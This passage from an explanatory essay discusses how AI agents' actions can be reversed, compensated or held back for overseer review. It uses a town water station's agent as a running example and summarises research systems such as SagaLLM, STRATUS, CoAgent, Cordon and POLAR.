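| Order chlorine | Cancel the order for a $60 fee | The town has lost $60 |
| Raise the dosing schedule | Restore the old schedule | About 420 cubic metres of water have the higher dose |
| Notify residents | Send a correction | People have read the first notice, and some will miss the second |

The agent can restore the previous schedule exactly, but it cannot undo the effect of the change on the water. It can offset the order at a cost. It can correct the notice only by sending another message.

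Sagas run compensating actions in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the order first and then lost contact with the dosing equipment, the station would keep using chlorine at the higher rate with no delivery coming. Restoring the schedule first avoids this. The notice is an exception, because in strict reverse order the agent would tell residents that the dose was back to normal before it was. The correction should go out last, once somebody has confirmed the change.

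### SagaLLM's record of what has happened

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) adapted the method for groups of language-model agents. For each step, their software records the inputs and outputs, the agent's reasons, the compensating action and the steps that depend on it. When a step fails, the software uses these dependencies to work out what to compensate and in what order. In their main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Berlin and Cologne. If one booking fails, the software cancels the others and the agents replan the affected part.

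In March 2025 Chang and Geng tried the design on four planning problems, two about a Thanksgiving dinner and two about getting guests to a wedding. The problems involved schedules rather than real bookings, so no compensating action had to comply with an airline's refund rules. The results are mostly descriptions of individual plans, which makes it hard to say how often the method works.

A model that loses track of what it has done can't choose what to reverse. In the wedding problem, an accident at one o'clock triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, one of the models that Chang and Geng tested without their software, responded with a plan in which a guest set off for the airport just after one, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM therefore keeps a log of completed actions outside the model, where replanning cannot change it. Newer models make fewer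 such mistakes, but an outside log is easy to keep and the centre needs one anyway.

SagaLLM cannot recover a cancellation fee, and a cancellation works only if the hotel or railway still accepts it.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

Reversal is easier when everything an agent changes is inside one computer system. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Each attempted repair has at most 20 commands. STRATUS notes the state of the service beforehand and puts each change on a stack, along with the state it replaced. It then compares the severity of the fault before and after the attempt:

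severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the w's are weights. If severity has risen, or the service has crashed, an undo agent works down the stack from the most recent change and restores each earlier state. Otherwise the repair stands.

In one illustration, a repair with a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen, Pan and colleagues say an undone repair leaves no externally visible trace, meaning that the other agents never see the intermediate states, but customers whose requests failed while severity was at 30 would have noticed the failures.

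They tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of emulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries after undoing | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone helped little because each attempt began in the mess left by the last one. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap is large. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that evidence for practices like this one still comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds rather than live services.

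STRATUS refuses any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The guarantee also assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves outside systems.

A severity score would also have missed the town's problem, because contaminated chlorine sets off no alarm while it is still in the supplier's warehouse. The centre's rejection therefore has to trigger the reversal.

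### CoAgent and preparing the reversal first

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every tool that changes something three parts. "Prepare" saves what a reversal will need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of the tables and their contents.

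CoAgent needs these reversals because it lets several agents change the same system at once. It ranks the agents before they start. If their changes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in the right order, without calling a language model.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks chosen to interfere with each other, with ten trials of each pair. Agents with no coordination succeeded in 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of the success rate of agents that worked one after the other, and finished 1.4 times as fast. In a separate experiment, a tool-building agent wrote 12 tools for changing a computer cluster, and each had a reversal that ran.

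A system cannot undo a sent email or a payment, however well it prepares. CoAgent labels tools that take such actions unrecoverable and does not run them until every agent with an earlier rank has finished. It also deletes its saved copies as soon as an agent's session is complete, on the assumption that nobody will want to undo the work after that. A disconnected station would have to keep those copies until the centre had reviewed the session, perhaps days later.

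### Cordon and holding effects back

Instead of undoing an effect, a system can delay it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox. Cordon then checks the whole task at once, including where each piece of information came from, and either releases everything or discards everything.

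Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 risky tasks to test this. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop risks they did not think of.

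The rollback test is more informative because it compares Cordon with Git, a version-control program that programmers already use. In 15 trials, the researchers ran a bad step, reversed it and checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15, with a median rollback time of about four milliseconds. Two standard ways of restoring files with Git passed none because they left stray files behind. A more thorough Git clean-up passed 12, but it did not restore changed file permissions.

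Cordon cannot recall an action after releasing it, and it cannot hold back or undo actions taken through tools that bypass it. If it crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

Cordon's checks are software, so they could continue at the station during an outage. Only actions that need a person's approval would have to wait in the outbox for the centre.

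### Why a reversal may not work

By the time the overseer rejects an action, other people may already have acted on its result. Suppose the staff at station 4 hear that station 3 has a delivery coming and use up their own reserve. Cancelling station 3's order doesn't refill that reserve. Lyu and colleagues observed the same difficulty between two software agents. One was repairing a service that ran on a faulty software image, while the other built a trial copy of the service from the image it had read before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy still had the fault.

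CoAgent notifies any agent that relied on the old information and lets it decide what to repair. This usually worked in the test, but in five of the 100 trials the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to its task. The town could notify station 4 in this way, but it has no equivalent for residents who have gone out to buy bottled water.

A reversal may need permission that the agent no longer has. A centre that rejects an order might sensibly revoke the agent's access to the supplier's account, which would also stop the agent from cancelling the order. The town could avoid this by keeping a separate credential that can only cancel orders. The town should still control who uses it, because an attacker could do harm by cancelling an order for chlorine that the station needs.

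The reversal may also fail. If each compensating action works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the station's three actions will all succeed about 86% of the time. For a task with 20 steps, the figure is about 36%. The station can safely repeat a cancellation, but repeating a refund could make the town pay twice.

Finally, a model may choose the wrong compensating action. An agent that had given too much chlorine for 50 minutes might give too little for the next 50. The average dose would look right, but residents would have received over-chlorinated water and then water that might not be properly disinfected. STRATUS avoids this risk by having its undo agent follow the stack mechanically, although its designers are exploring letting a language model choose which changes to undo. The mechanical version seems better for a waterworks, with a person handling anything it can't.

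Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to find the reversal before the agent acts. People write down in advance which tool reverses which, and the software scores each step. An exact reversal can score 1, a compensation loses points according to its cost, and an irreversible outside effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If the town's experts counted the $60 fee as a 10% loss, the station's three steps would score

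min(1, 0.9, 0) = 0

POLAR blocks anything below 0.8, so it would allow the dose and the order but refuse the notice.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With POLAR, average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business, and the model that did best without POLAR did worse with it in all three businesses. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm avoided, so blocking actions may still have been worthwhile. Kang and colleagues caution that a reversal found in advance is a hypothesis and "not proof that recovery will succeed".

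Somebody therefore has to check that a reversal worked. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. Before a rollback, the system shows the user which effects it cannot compensate for automatically. A separate verifier then checks the application itself instead of relying on the agent's report. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more able to recover from mistakes with this system than with a chat interface, and trusted the agent more. The study replayed the same outcomes in both versions, so it did not test whether the system improved recovery. At station 3, the equivalent check would be to read the dosing pump's own display and ask the supplier to confirm the cancellation.

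### Reversing what an agent remembers

An agent with lasting memory can carry a rejected decision into later work. After the outage, station 3's agent might have stored a note that supplier A is quick and reliable. Cancelling the order would leave the note in place, and the agent might rely on it next month.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents of this kind and classified them by what they do with stored information. Of the ten stages they considered, rollback came up least often, in 27 works, compared with 269 for retrieval. The count of 27 overstates the work on any one kind of rollback because it combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. They found the last of these rarer still. The survey covers research rather than products and does not claim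 to be complete, but the shortage it found is in the ability the overseer most needs after an outage.

They attribute the shortage to the fact that few systems record, at the time of an action, which stored information led to it. Without that record, the centre can delete the note about supplier A but can't find the other decisions that relied on it. Deleting the note may not be enough, since a summary the agent wrote earlier can preserve the same claim.

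### Does good reversal justify more freedom?

If the centre can reverse a bad decision cheaply, it seems reasonable to let a disconnected agent decide more for itself. The expected-cost rule supports this. Let r be the chance that a reversal works, K its cost and H the harm if it fails. The expected harm from a bad action is then

rK + (1 − r)H

instead of H. Suppose cancelling a chlorine order costs $60 and works 95% of the time, and a bad delivery that reaches the pipes costs $50,000. The expected harm from a bad order falls from $50,000 to 0.95 × $60 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,557. With a $100 surcharge for a late order, the agent should now order as long as the chance that the centre would refuse is below 3.8%, compared with just under 0.2% before. At the earlier rate of one withdrawn permission every 1,000 hours, it could go on ordering for about 38 hours without contact instead of two.

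But 95% is the wrong value for r in a 38-hour outage, because the supplier accepts cancellations for only two hours. If only half the orders could still be cancelled when the centre reviewed them, r would be 47.5% and the expected harm about $26,000. The agent should then stop after less than four hours, so almost all of the extra freedom depended on a cancellation rate that would not hold in a long outage.

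The evidence largely supports the objection that reversal works well only for effects that stay inside the system. STRATUS restores the settings of a cloud service, CoAgent's reversals were tested on a cluster, and Cordon's rollback was tested on files. All three refuse, convert or hold back actions they can't reverse. None of the tests shows that an agent can undo something it has done to a person or another company.

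Changing a setting inside the system can also have effects outside it that can't be reversed. An agent running a town's water treatment can restore the previous dosing schedule in a second, but it can't recall treated water that has already left the station. The town should judge whether a change is reversible by what the setting controls.

Being able to reverse actions well therefore justifies letting the agent draft orders, reorganise records or change an alarm threshold throughout the outage, provided somebody keeps the earlier versions and nothing harmful happens in the meantime. It justifies slightly more freedom to place orders, limited by the supplier's cancellation deadline, but no more freedom to send notices. More freedom also adds to the review backlog, so more cancellation deadlines pass before anybody checks what the agent did.

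### Holding an effect back or undoing it later

Holding back a good action harms the town by delaying it, while reversing a bad action already taken is expensive or incomplete. Holding is therefore better for actions that can wait and can't be undone, such as sending the notice about the taste of chlorine. If the agent had kept the notice in an outbox until four o'clock, the centre could have discarded it, and no resident would have needed a correction.

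Holding an action doesn't work when the agent needs to see its result before continuing. Lyu and colleagues note that on computer clusters, an agent has to run a command and observe its effect to decide what to try next. Cordon avoids this problem for files by letting the agent work on a shadow copy, but a water main has no such copy. The station has to dose real water and measure it to find out whether a new dose gives the right chlorine level. The agent therefore needs small steps, hard limits in the conventional controllers and a saved schedule to return to.

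Many orders allow the agent to combine both methods. The agent can ask the supplier to reserve the chlorine and delay loading it, which secures a place in the queue while leaving time to cancel. The reservation is worth paying for if it costs less than the late surcharge.

Neither delaying a boil-water notice nor reversing it later works, because a delay could make people ill and nobody can recall the notice once it is sent. The town has to make the alarms that trigger the notice more reliable, for example by requiring two separate sensors to agree, and accept that it will occasionally send an unnecessary notice.
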